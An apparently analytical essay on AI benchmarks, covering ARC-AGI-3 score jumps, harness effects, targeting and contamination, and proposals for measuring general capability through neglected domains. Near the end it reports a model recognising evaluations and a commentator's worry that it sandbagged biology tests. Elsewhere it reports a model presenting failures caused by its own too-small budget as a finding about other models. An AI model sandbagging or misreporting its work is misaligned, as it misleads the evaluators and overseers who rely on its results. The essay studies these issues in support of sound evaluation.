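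Squaring the ratio of human to model actions makes progress look more abrupt than it is. A model that completes every level but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and if the next release needs half as many actions, it scores 100%. The human score of 100% means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average tester at about 48%, based on the official play logs.

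### From under 1% to nearly 100%

The table gives the main results for all three tests. The contest results come from private tasks, and the official ARC-AGI-3 results for commercial models come from the semi-private games. The standard harness carries only a model's visible notes from one move to the next, while a provider adapter also carries the model's private reasoning.

| Date | Test | System | Score | Time since the test's launch |
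|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 0% | About 1 year |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 5% | Nearly 5 years |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview | 75.7% | 5 years |
| April 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3, medium effort | 2.9% | 1 month |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | 9 months |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | 9 months |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner | 91.25% | 21 months |
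| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | At launch |
| May 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 1 month |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 4 months |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 4 months |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapter | 5 months |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% standard | 8 months |
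| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% adapter | 8 months |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% standard, 97.5% adapter | 8 months |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Contest winner | 72.56% | 8 months |

The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the foundation released on 4 December. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms the ARC-AGI-2 winner's score.

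Astra was released on 3 September 2026, five months after ARC-AGI-3 launched on 25 March, but developers could have started much earlier. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes three games that the foundation published on 17 July 2025, along with a month-long contest. From then on, anyone could study the format and build similar games. Counting from the preview, it took nearly 14 months to reach Astra's scores.

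Models made almost no progress for most of that time. Almost ten months after the preview, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize reviewed 160 of the two models' replays and reasoning traces for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and found that the models often saw what an action did but failed to turn it into a rule. Opus completed the first level of one game while mistakenly believing that clicking teleported its character, then got stuck applying the same theory to the second level.

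The models also kept mistaking the games for famous ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20 for Breakout, although ls20 was one of the three games in the preview. If OpenAI had trained the model heavily on games of this kind, the model would have been unlikely to make that mistake. So either OpenAI had not yet targeted the test or its efforts had not worked, and nearly all of the rise came between May and September.

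### Why one model has two scores

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now lists results from two harnesses, after a dispute with OpenAI in July. Under the standard harness, the model sees the screen, writes a reply and names an action, and the harness carries the reply forward to the next turn. OpenAI's models do most of their reasoning in hidden text before they reply. The harness discarded that reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time from only its past moves and some brief notes.

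The model also lost many of its past moves, because the harness deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, no more than about 42 screens would fit. OpenAI reran the games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long record instead of cutting off the beginning. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

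The provider adapter applies the same two settings. In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra hardly needed to reason at length when its memory was intact, but more reasoning helped a lot when it wasn't, probably because the model had to reconstruct the game on every turn. Oddly, Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little, possibly because a model that can't think in private thinks in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

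Which score is better depends on its purpose. The standard harness treats every provider's model alike, and ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But the human testers remembered their reasoning from one move to the next. Someone left with only a page of notes after each move would also do much worse. The provider adapter is therefore closer to the conditions in which people played, and to the way customers use the model.

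According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet's rule excludes harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that any customer can switch on. He accepted that this creates "a potential parity issue", since each provider offers different settings, but thought it tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost. The issue arose in December, when Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness, while Astra scored 100% with its adapter. Faisal gives no adapter score for Fable, so these figures don't show which model is better at the games.

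### Public games and hidden games

Several of the most impressive ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the 25 public games, which are easier than the semi-private ones, so the two sets of scores don't belong in the same series. The Decoder's headline compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score comes from the public games. Opus 5's comes from the semi-private games and is about four times the previous record of 7.8%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Sol was ahead.

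Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far and use it to plan. With no change to the models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 99%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95%. The scores are this high partly because the team reran any game below 80% with a second model or at a higher setting and kept the better result. The harness's designers could also see the games. ARC Prize has published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show how little a public score proves.

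Neither replayed moves nor a harness tuned to particular games should help on hidden games. ARC Prize checked this before the launch by hiring researchers to build harnesses around three games, then trying those harnesses on other games. Claude Opus 4.6's scores of 97.1% and 0% with one harness, mentioned earlier, come from those tests.

The semi-private games offer less protection than the private ones, because OpenAI's servers had received them during tests of at least three models before the company released Astra. Nothing suggests that OpenAI trained on them, but only its own promises and policies would have kept it from doing so.

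Even when the test games are private, a developer can train on thousands of invented games in the same format. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this domain-specific overfitting and says the official leaderboard will discount it "to the extent possible". That extent may be limited, because ARC Prize controls the harness and can exclude one that contains advice about the games, but it can't see a developer's training data.

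A small, specialised system can do well on hidden tasks. A network with 7 million parameters, described in one of the prize-winning papers of 2025, reached about 45% on ARC-AGI-1. The released o3 scored 41% at its low setting, though not necessarily on the same puzzles. The small network can't hold a conversation or write a program, so a good score on unseen puzzles shows only that it generalises to more puzzles of the same kind.

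Counting actions doesn't solve the problem either. With the provider adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize treats this as a sign of efficient learning, but the count leaves out any practice during training, which Chollet's definition of intelligence takes into account. A model that had played a million similar games would also need few moves to work out the next one.

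### What the prizes changed

There is direct evidence that prizes lead developers to target a domain. When ARC Prize (2024) announced the results of its first contest, which had over $1 million in prizes, it knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had changed their priorities to work on ARC-AGI. Several large corporate labs had also told it about internal projects. The best score in the contest rose from 33% to 55.5% in about six months.

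The 2026 contest offered $2 million, and ARC Prize added payments partway through for the best open-source entries so far. According to Faisal, 8,466 teams entered the two competitions, compared with 1,455 in 2025. On ARC-AGI-2, the winning score rose from 24% to 91.25% within a year. Yi-Chia Chen, who scored the 91.25%, collected about $450,000 in all.

The contests give the clearest measure of how fast deliberate work can raise a score, because entrants set out to do well on one test. Tufa Labs won the preview contest in August 2025 with 12.58% on three hidden games. Its program used a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, and needed about 256,000 actions. The same lab won the full ARC-AGI-3 competition in 2026 with 72.56%. ARC Prize had set the entry deadline at 2 November, just over seven months after the launch. The games and scoring details had changed since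 the preview, and better open models may have helped, so the gain isn't purely a result of targeting. Still, a team far smaller than OpenAI scored over 70% on games it had never seen.

Publicity explains the leading developers' interest better than the prize money, which is tiny beside what they spend on training environments and which a company can only claim by publishing its code. ARC Prize announced the o3 preview's scores in person at an OpenAI event, alongside the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) lists a conversation between Altman and Chollet as part of the launch. When a benchmark is published with every leading model scoring below 1%, developers have a good reason to want the first high score.

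Prizes can also cause contamination by accident. ARC Prize requires winners to publish their code, so solvers and practice puzzles end up on the web, where developers collect pretraining data. A model could learn a good deal about ARC from them even if its developer had never thought about the test.

### Targeting, general improvement or better harnesses

Better harnesses account for only part of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores. The harness explains the whole gap between Astra's 62.7% and 99.9%, because the model was the same. But in the standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September, and the published descriptions show no important change to that harness. Claude Opus 5's 30.2% is harder to interpret, because part of its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol may have come from features of Anthropic's interface that kept more of the model's reasoning, which was one of the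 points in dispute in July.

Much of the improvement in the standard harness seems to have come from better notes. Astra invented a shorthand for each game, recording its position in one as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and listing its planned moves in order. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models but found Astra's unusually precise and compact. Training on long software projects may have improved this skill, as with the notes in Earthborne Rangers.

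General improvement would also explain the same model's jump in Earthborne Rangers, a test with no prize and far less publicity. By December, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also done well on ARC-AGI-3, but all three developers had advertised ARC results before, so they had a motive to train for the new test. A high score from a developer that had never shown interest in ARC would be stronger evidence of general improvement.

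A benchmark score can rise sharply even if nobody has targeted the benchmark. On some benchmarks, a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score, and ARC-AGI-3 strengthens this effect by squaring efficiency in its scoring. In replays, ARC Prize found that leading models tended either to miss how a game worked or, once they understood it, to play about as efficiently as a person, whereas it had expected them to solve games but waste many more moves than people. A model slightly better at understanding games could therefore go from near zero to a high score in many of them at once.

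The case for targeting rests on motive, opportunity and the history of the first two tests. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on ARC puzzles and said so. It had a strong reason to do something similar for ARC-AGI-3, and a company that can build a copy of an office application can build small grid games. But nobody has published evidence for ARC-AGI-3 comparable to the colour codes, such as a model using the names of mechanics from the public games when it plays a hidden one. On present evidence, general improvement probably accounts for most of the gain, and keeping the models' reasoning added a good deal. Targeting may have contributed anything from nothing to a large share.

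ARC Prize could narrow that range by running older models in the better harness. GPT-5.4 came out before the launch, so OpenAI can't have trained it on anything published that day, although it could have used the three preview games. It scored 0.2% in the standard harness. If it reached 30% on the semi-private games with a provider adapter, much of the rise since March would be due to memory, and less of it could be attributed to targeting. If it still scored close to zero, the models must have changed a great deal in five months. OpenAI could then settle how much of that change came from practice on similar games by disclosing what Astra was trained on.

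## How to track general capability with neglected domains

Developers can begin to train heavily on a neglected domain within months of a test on it being published, so no single test stays useful for long. To track general capability, researchers need a supply of neglected domains and rules for using them that are set before any scores are seen.

### A measurement procedure

Researchers should start by writing a rule for choosing domains and applying it blind, which avoids the bias towards famous failures. They might take a catalogue of published card games, strike out any that a developer has mentioned, and draw eight of the rest at random. To keep the list secret for a while, they can publish its hash, a short code that anyone can compute from the list and that changes if even one letter is altered. When they release the list, readers can check that it existed before the scores did.

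The tasks also have to be hard enough for current models. According to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), reasoning tests used to be short, text-only tasks that were easy to grade and that experts did better than AI, but designers now have to give up at least one of these properties. Epoch AI's staff tried a task that wasn't text-only. They laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them and asked models which step of the manual first used each one. The best models scored around 40%, although people could probably finish in well under half an hour. Probably no developer had trained for this, but a model could fail because of poor vision rather than poor reasoning. A long card game avoids that problem, but each result takes hours of play.

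Each neglected domain then needs to be paired with a similarly difficult one that developers have trained models for, because a low score alone could just mean that the domain is hard. Some existing tests already form rough pairs.

| Neglected domain | More familiar partner | Main remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mystery Game Puzzles | Chess Puzzles | The rules of the two games |
| Earthborne Rangers | Slay the Spire | One test counts objectives, the other counts wins |
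| MirrorCode in Ada | MirrorCode in Go | How well each language suits the program |

Researchers can match the difficulty of the two tasks by giving both to people who have practiced them equally, then adjusting one task, for example by using a stronger opponent, until the scores match. They should also test an older model on both tasks, since the furniture puzzle suggests that people and models find different things hard.

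The test setup should also be chosen in advance, because one model can get very different scores in different harnesses and its developer has an incentive to advertise the best one. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, for example, it highlighted the higher of the model's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, according to EconoTimes. Any exceptions should be planned in advance as well. In Earthborne Rangers, Epoch AI now condenses every model's record at 250,000 tokens, except for the Claude Fable models, which do better with a higher limit. It used to run each model at two limits and keep the better score. Because scores are noisy, this slightly inflates the result, so some older scores on the leaderboard may be a little high compared with newer ones.

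Researchers should keep some domains undisclosed in a reserve, and drop a domain from the main average once it attracts attention, for instance when a developer reports a score on it. Testing the dropped domain is still useful, because if its scores start to rise faster than those in the reserve, that suggests developers are targeting it.

Dropping tasks because models can do them distorts a capability trend. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, removed a basic chart-making task from their tests of Epoch AI's own work because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. That makes sense for finding out what AI still can't do, but it lowers the average score. If ten remaining tasks average 65% and the removed one would score 100%, putting it back would raise the average to 68%. A team that kept removing solved tasks could report a flat average for years while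 models improved.

### How much a score can vary by luck

A model that scores 35% on 100 items might have done better or worse on another 100 from the same game. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.093

or about 9 points, so the model's true success rate is probably between 26% and 44%. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

Many published rankings depend on differences smaller than this. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives Claude Sonnet 5.5 a score of 75.5% on long professional tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 73.5%, each with a margin of error of almost 5 points, so their order could easily be due to chance.

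When two models attempt the same items, comparing their results item by item gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. Suppose one model solves 35 of 100 puzzles and its successor solves 45. If the successor solved the same 35 plus ten more, the 10-point gain has a margin of error of about 6 points and is probably real. If it solved 25 new puzzles but failed 15 that the older model had solved, the margin is about 12 points and the gain could be luck. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a benchmark publishes only totals.

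The margin of error accounts only for the choice of items within one game. Adding more positions from that game doesn't show how well a model plays other games, so money for extra items is often better spent on extra domains.

### Comparing a score with the index's prediction

Suppose a model's ECI predicts a score of 50% in an obscure game, but the model scores 35%, a residual of −15 points. That exceeds the 9-point margin of error for 100 items, but the prediction is also uncertain. If the prediction's margin is 10 points, the combined margin is about 14, and the residual is barely outside it. In a table of 20 models, about one should also fall outside its margin by chance.

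The ECI formula converts the residual into index points. In a game with a slope of 0.08, like WeirdML's, a model that scores 35% instead of the predicted 50% performs like a model with an ECI 7.7 points lower. With a slope of 0.21, like ARC-AGI's, the difference is only 2.9 points. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports ECIs of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 166 for GPT-6 Astra, a gap of 4 points. The same 15-percentage-point shortfall can therefore equal less than one model generation or nearly two.

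Epoch AI publishes a chart for Earthborne Rangers that shows each model's score beside the score predicted by its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A model that scores below its prediction may be unusually bad at the game, the harness may not suit it, or targeting may have inflated its results on the benchmarks behind the ECI. One game isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but a model that falls short in eight unrelated neglected domains probably has an inflated ECI.

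A residual compares a model with other models, so it can't show that the whole field is lagging. The prediction comes from a curve fitted to scores in the same game, so if every model plays badly, the curve is low and the residuals still average near zero. The slope is more informative about the field, because it will be close to zero if the game hardly benefits from general progress. Researchers can also fit the curve to models released before a certain date and compare later models with it without refitting it. If most of the later models fall below the curve, gains on the index now come with smaller gains in the game than they used to.

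### Carry-over between model generations

Suppose a new model scores 80% in a trained domain where its predecessor scored 40%. In the neglected partner domain, it scores 55% and its predecessor scored 30%. The carry-over ratio is the gain in the neglected domain divided by the gain in the trained one:

(55 − 30) ÷ (80 − 40) = 25 ÷ 40 ≈ 0.63

The same calculation is possible in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success:

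- trained domain: ln(0.80 ÷ 0.20) − ln(0.40 ÷ 0.60) ≈ 1.792
- neglected domain: ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) − ln(0.30 ÷ 0.70) ≈ 1.048
- ratio: 1.048 ÷ 1.792 ≈ 0.58

The two answers are close because none of the four scores is near 0% or 100%. When scores are near those extremes, the choice of scale can change the conclusion. If the trained domain had risen from 80% to 95% and the neglected one from 30% to 45%, both would have gained 15 points, for a ratio of 1. In log-odds the ratio would be about 0.41, because getting from 80% to 95% means eliminating three-quarters of the remaining failures. The ratio in points would suggest that all of the improvement carried over, while the ratio in log-odds would suggest that less than half of it did.

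Log-odds are usually the better choice because the ECI assumes that they rise in proportion to capability. But they rise faster on benchmarks with a steeper slope. If the neglected domain had a slope of 0.08 and the trained one 0.21, a model that had improved equally in both would show a log-odds gain in the neglected domain only 0.38 times as large as in the trained one. Partner domains should therefore match in slope as well as difficulty. If their slopes differ, researchers can divide each gain by the benchmark's slope, provided they have results from enough models on both benchmarks to estimate the slopes.

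A single pair of domains gives a very rough ratio. If each of the four scores comes from 100 fresh items, sampling error alone means the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 1.0, so carry-over could be weak or complete. Averaging ten pairs with independent errors would reduce the margin of error from about 0.38 to 0.12.

Even a precise ratio is not the transfer rate, because a larger network with more pretraining could do better in both domains without any skill passing from one to the other. The ratio would also rise with hidden training in the neglected domain and fall with heavier targeting of the trained domain. For example, if extra practice raised the trained score to 90% instead of 80%, the ratio would fall from 0.63 to 0.5 even though the model was no less general. It is best to publish the neglected domain's own gain next to the ratio, so that readers can see whether the numerator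 or the denominator changed.

### Secrecy against scrutiny

The reserve works only if developers don't know what is in it, but this secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding its mistakes. The audit of Earthborne Rangers found a bug in the game engine, which Epoch AI fixed in late August 2026. A similar bug in Mystery Game Puzzles could last much longer because outsiders can't see what Epoch AI is testing. A wrong answer key would lower every model's score, and to outsiders that would look like a failure to generalise.

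Testing a commercial model also exposes the questions to its provider. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, the game developer Lukas Donkers acknowledges a small risk of leakage from ARC Prize's semi-private games. The fully private games avoid that risk because entrants submit their code, but OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to hand over their leading models. Anyone can run an open-weight model on private hardware, which protects the questions best, but these models usually trail the leading commercial ones.

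A zero-data-retention agreement can reduce the exposure. Under it, the provider promises not to store a customer's prompts and answers after processing them. These terms are common enough that Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a buying guide for small IT teams, covers them along with prices. Testers should ask for such an agreement, check it for exceptions and publish what it covers. But they can't inspect the provider's servers, so the agreement makes misuse legally punishable without giving them a way to detect it.

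Testers can also ask developers whether they trained for the test. Gregory Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, says in the same interview that the foundation always asks providers, "have you explicitly trained on ARC? If so, how?" A company could lie, but lying on the record is riskier. ARC Prize also insists on testing models that are on sale to the public, so a developer can't submit a special version built for the games.

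An outside audit is the best compromise between keeping a test secret and letting others scrutinise it. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, sees everything and publishes a judgement without revealing the questions. Epoch AI's contract with Generality Labs shows some of the limits. Epoch AI paid for the audit and rejected most of the auditors' suggestions. The audit format wasn't yet standardised, and the auditors gave no overall verdict on the Earthborne Rangers test. Epoch AI did publish the main findings and its reasons for rejecting the advice, so readers can judge the disagreement. An audit of a secret test would deserve more trust if the auditor could publish its findings without the client's approval.

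Researchers can also reveal the reserve in parts. If a program generates 500 positions, they can use 100 in each of five rounds and publish each batch some time after its round so that outsiders can check the answers. They can also test each new model on one old batch and one fresh one. A much better score on the old batch would suggest a leak, though with 100 positions in each, the gap would have to exceed about 13 points to stand out from chance variation. This check can't catch a developer that has identified the game and trained its model on the game in general, because both scores would rise.

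Once a game is widely known, it has to be replaced, and building a new one is expensive. ARC Prize needed eleven game developers to build ARC-AGI-3. Each game began as a half-page description, was played internally, and was then tested on people who had never seen it. If they couldn't beat it, it was reworked. A small research group could not do this every year, so it would have to rely on published games that nobody has noticed.

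### Two models with the same index

Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports how six models performed on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, graded by hand against the standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but on these tasks Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. No model met the employee standard on any task.

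These percentages are the share of grading-rubric items met, not the share of tasks completed. In the October round, where Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, Hong and colleagues said they would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it. The models tended to miss the hard items. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with a token budget so small that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch AI's house style, produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

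Between the two rounds, Anthropic's leading model went from 65% to 82% while OpenAI's stayed at 65%, even though both companies' models had moved up the index. Small changes in the tasks or the grading could account for some of this. The margin of error is also wider than the number of rubric items suggests, because one bad decision early in a project can make a model fail many items at once.

The gap is still large when converted to ECI points. If the work tasks behaved like benchmarks with slopes between 0.08 and 0.21, the difference between 65% and 82% would correspond to roughly 4 to 11 points, even though the index rates the two models as equal.

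Other models lead on other task sets. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields where they expect leading models to be most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading. However, they found it bad at software engineering. The benchmarks behind the ECI also show a split between subjects. Lee calculated separate indices by subject for the previous generation of models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

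An index is a weighted summary, so two models with different strengths can get the same score. The index can also leave out qualities that users care about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes mostly negative feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra despite its tie on the ECI, because the model solves very hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. The ECI remains a good summary of broad trends over several years, but a tie is weak evidence that two current models are interchangeable or would do equally well in a particular job.

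Epoch AI's tasks can help show whether neglected domains measure anything useful, although the tasks aren't a neglected domain themselves, since developers train heavily on coding and data analysis. If models that do better in obscure games than their ECI scores predict also tend to do better than predicted on Epoch AI's tasks, the games measure something practical that the index misses. Six models are too few to establish this, so the comparison would need several more rounds.

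### Detecting acceleration

Epoch AI considers the growth of the ECI very useful for detecting whether AI progress has sped up. Developers track similar figures, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes an "OpenAI ECI" among its measures of how much AI is speeding up research. But the index would also rise faster if developers bought more training data for the subjects it covers. Testing models in neglected domains can help distinguish this from a broad acceleration. Suppose the index gains 10 points in one year and 20 in the next. If models' scores in the neglected domains correspond to gains of 6 points and then 12, the acceleration is broad. If they correspond to 6 points in both years, it is confined to what developers train on.

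Testing models on a single obscure game can show that they are improving, but will almost never show that they are improving faster. Detecting a change of pace requires three scores, and the errors in all three add up. With one domain of 100 items and scores near 50%, the second gain has to exceed the first by about 24 points before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. With ten such independent domains, a difference of about 8 points is enough.

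The level of a score is a poor guide to how long it will stay there. When no leading model had reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3, Donkers told Push to Talk that he personally thought a big lab wouldn't solve the benchmark with money and compute, and that success would need a completely new paradigm. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the games with a provider adapter. Forecasters would do better to look at how scores in several neglected domains have moved with the index, and to expect sudden jumps on tasks where a model scores only once it understands the whole task.

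### Comparing open and closed models

Neglected domains can also show whether open-weight models are as close to the leaders as ordinary benchmarks suggest. Epoch AI suggests that open-weight developers, who have less money, may concentrate on a few central subjects such as coding and neglect a long tail of valuable ones. If so, the gap should be wider in neglected domains than on the index. Coding agents showed this pattern in esoteric languages, where Kimi K2.5 was far behind models that it nearly matched on ordinary software tests. The same method can compare Chinese developers with American ones, or OpenAI and Anthropic with nearer rivals such as Meta.

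To compare open and closed models fairly, testers would have to give the open models memory and tools as good as those that providers supply with the closed ones. They should also compare models released at about the same time. Even a reliable estimate of the lead wouldn't show how much it is worth. As Epoch AI points out, in a winner-take-all market a small gap in capability could let the leading companies capture most of the value.

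### What a test before release can bound

Companies test models for dangerous abilities before release, partly to find the most a user could get a model to do. A model that learns during use can exceed that limit without any change to its weights. Epoch AI concludes that pre-release tests "fail to bound capabilities" if AI can improve on the fly. Neglected domains are a good place to measure how serious this problem is, because models have the most left to learn there.

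In the setting where Claude Opus 5.5 gained five of Earthborne Rangers' 21 objectives through practice, a test without practice would have understated its eventual score by 24 percentage points. A score from one attempt per task therefore can't be treated as an upper limit, at least for models that can take useful notes. This doesn't mean the same model would gain 24 points at hacking or biology.

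A better test would give a model increasing amounts of practice and check whether its scores level off. If they are still rising when the money runs out, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Epoch AI's runs of 18 playthroughs added little to runs of 10, but a plateau in one setup is only weak evidence of a limit, since a better way of keeping notes might raise scores again. Reasoning budgets raise a similar problem, because experiments tend to find that each further gain requires multiplying the compute. Some abilities may therefore be too expensive to use at release but could become affordable as prices fall, which is a reason to test at several budgets and publish the whole curve.

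### Why a low score doesn't show that a model is safe

A model's danger depends on particular abilities, which can be strong while others are weak. GPT-6.2 Astra didn't meet Epoch AI's employee standard on a single task. Yet EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates the same model Critical for cybersecurity, a level above High, and High for biological and chemical risks. Hacking draws on coding, one of the skills developers train most. Neglected domains are chosen to be far from such skills, so failure there is very weak evidence about them.

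A low score may also not reflect the model's best effort. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it is being tested. When the model's results on some biology tests fell slightly, Mowshowitz worried that it might be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). A model has less obvious reason to sandbag in a board game than in a test of weapons knowledge, but an odd game with a scoring rule is easy to recognise as a test. Poor elicitation can also hide an ability, without any intent on the model's part.

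High scores are more useful for oversight than low ones. If a model does well in several domains that nobody trained it for, it may also have dangerous untrained abilities, so its developer has reason to test more widely before release. Low scores don't justify testing less, because a model that can't play an obscure card game may still be able to break into a computer.
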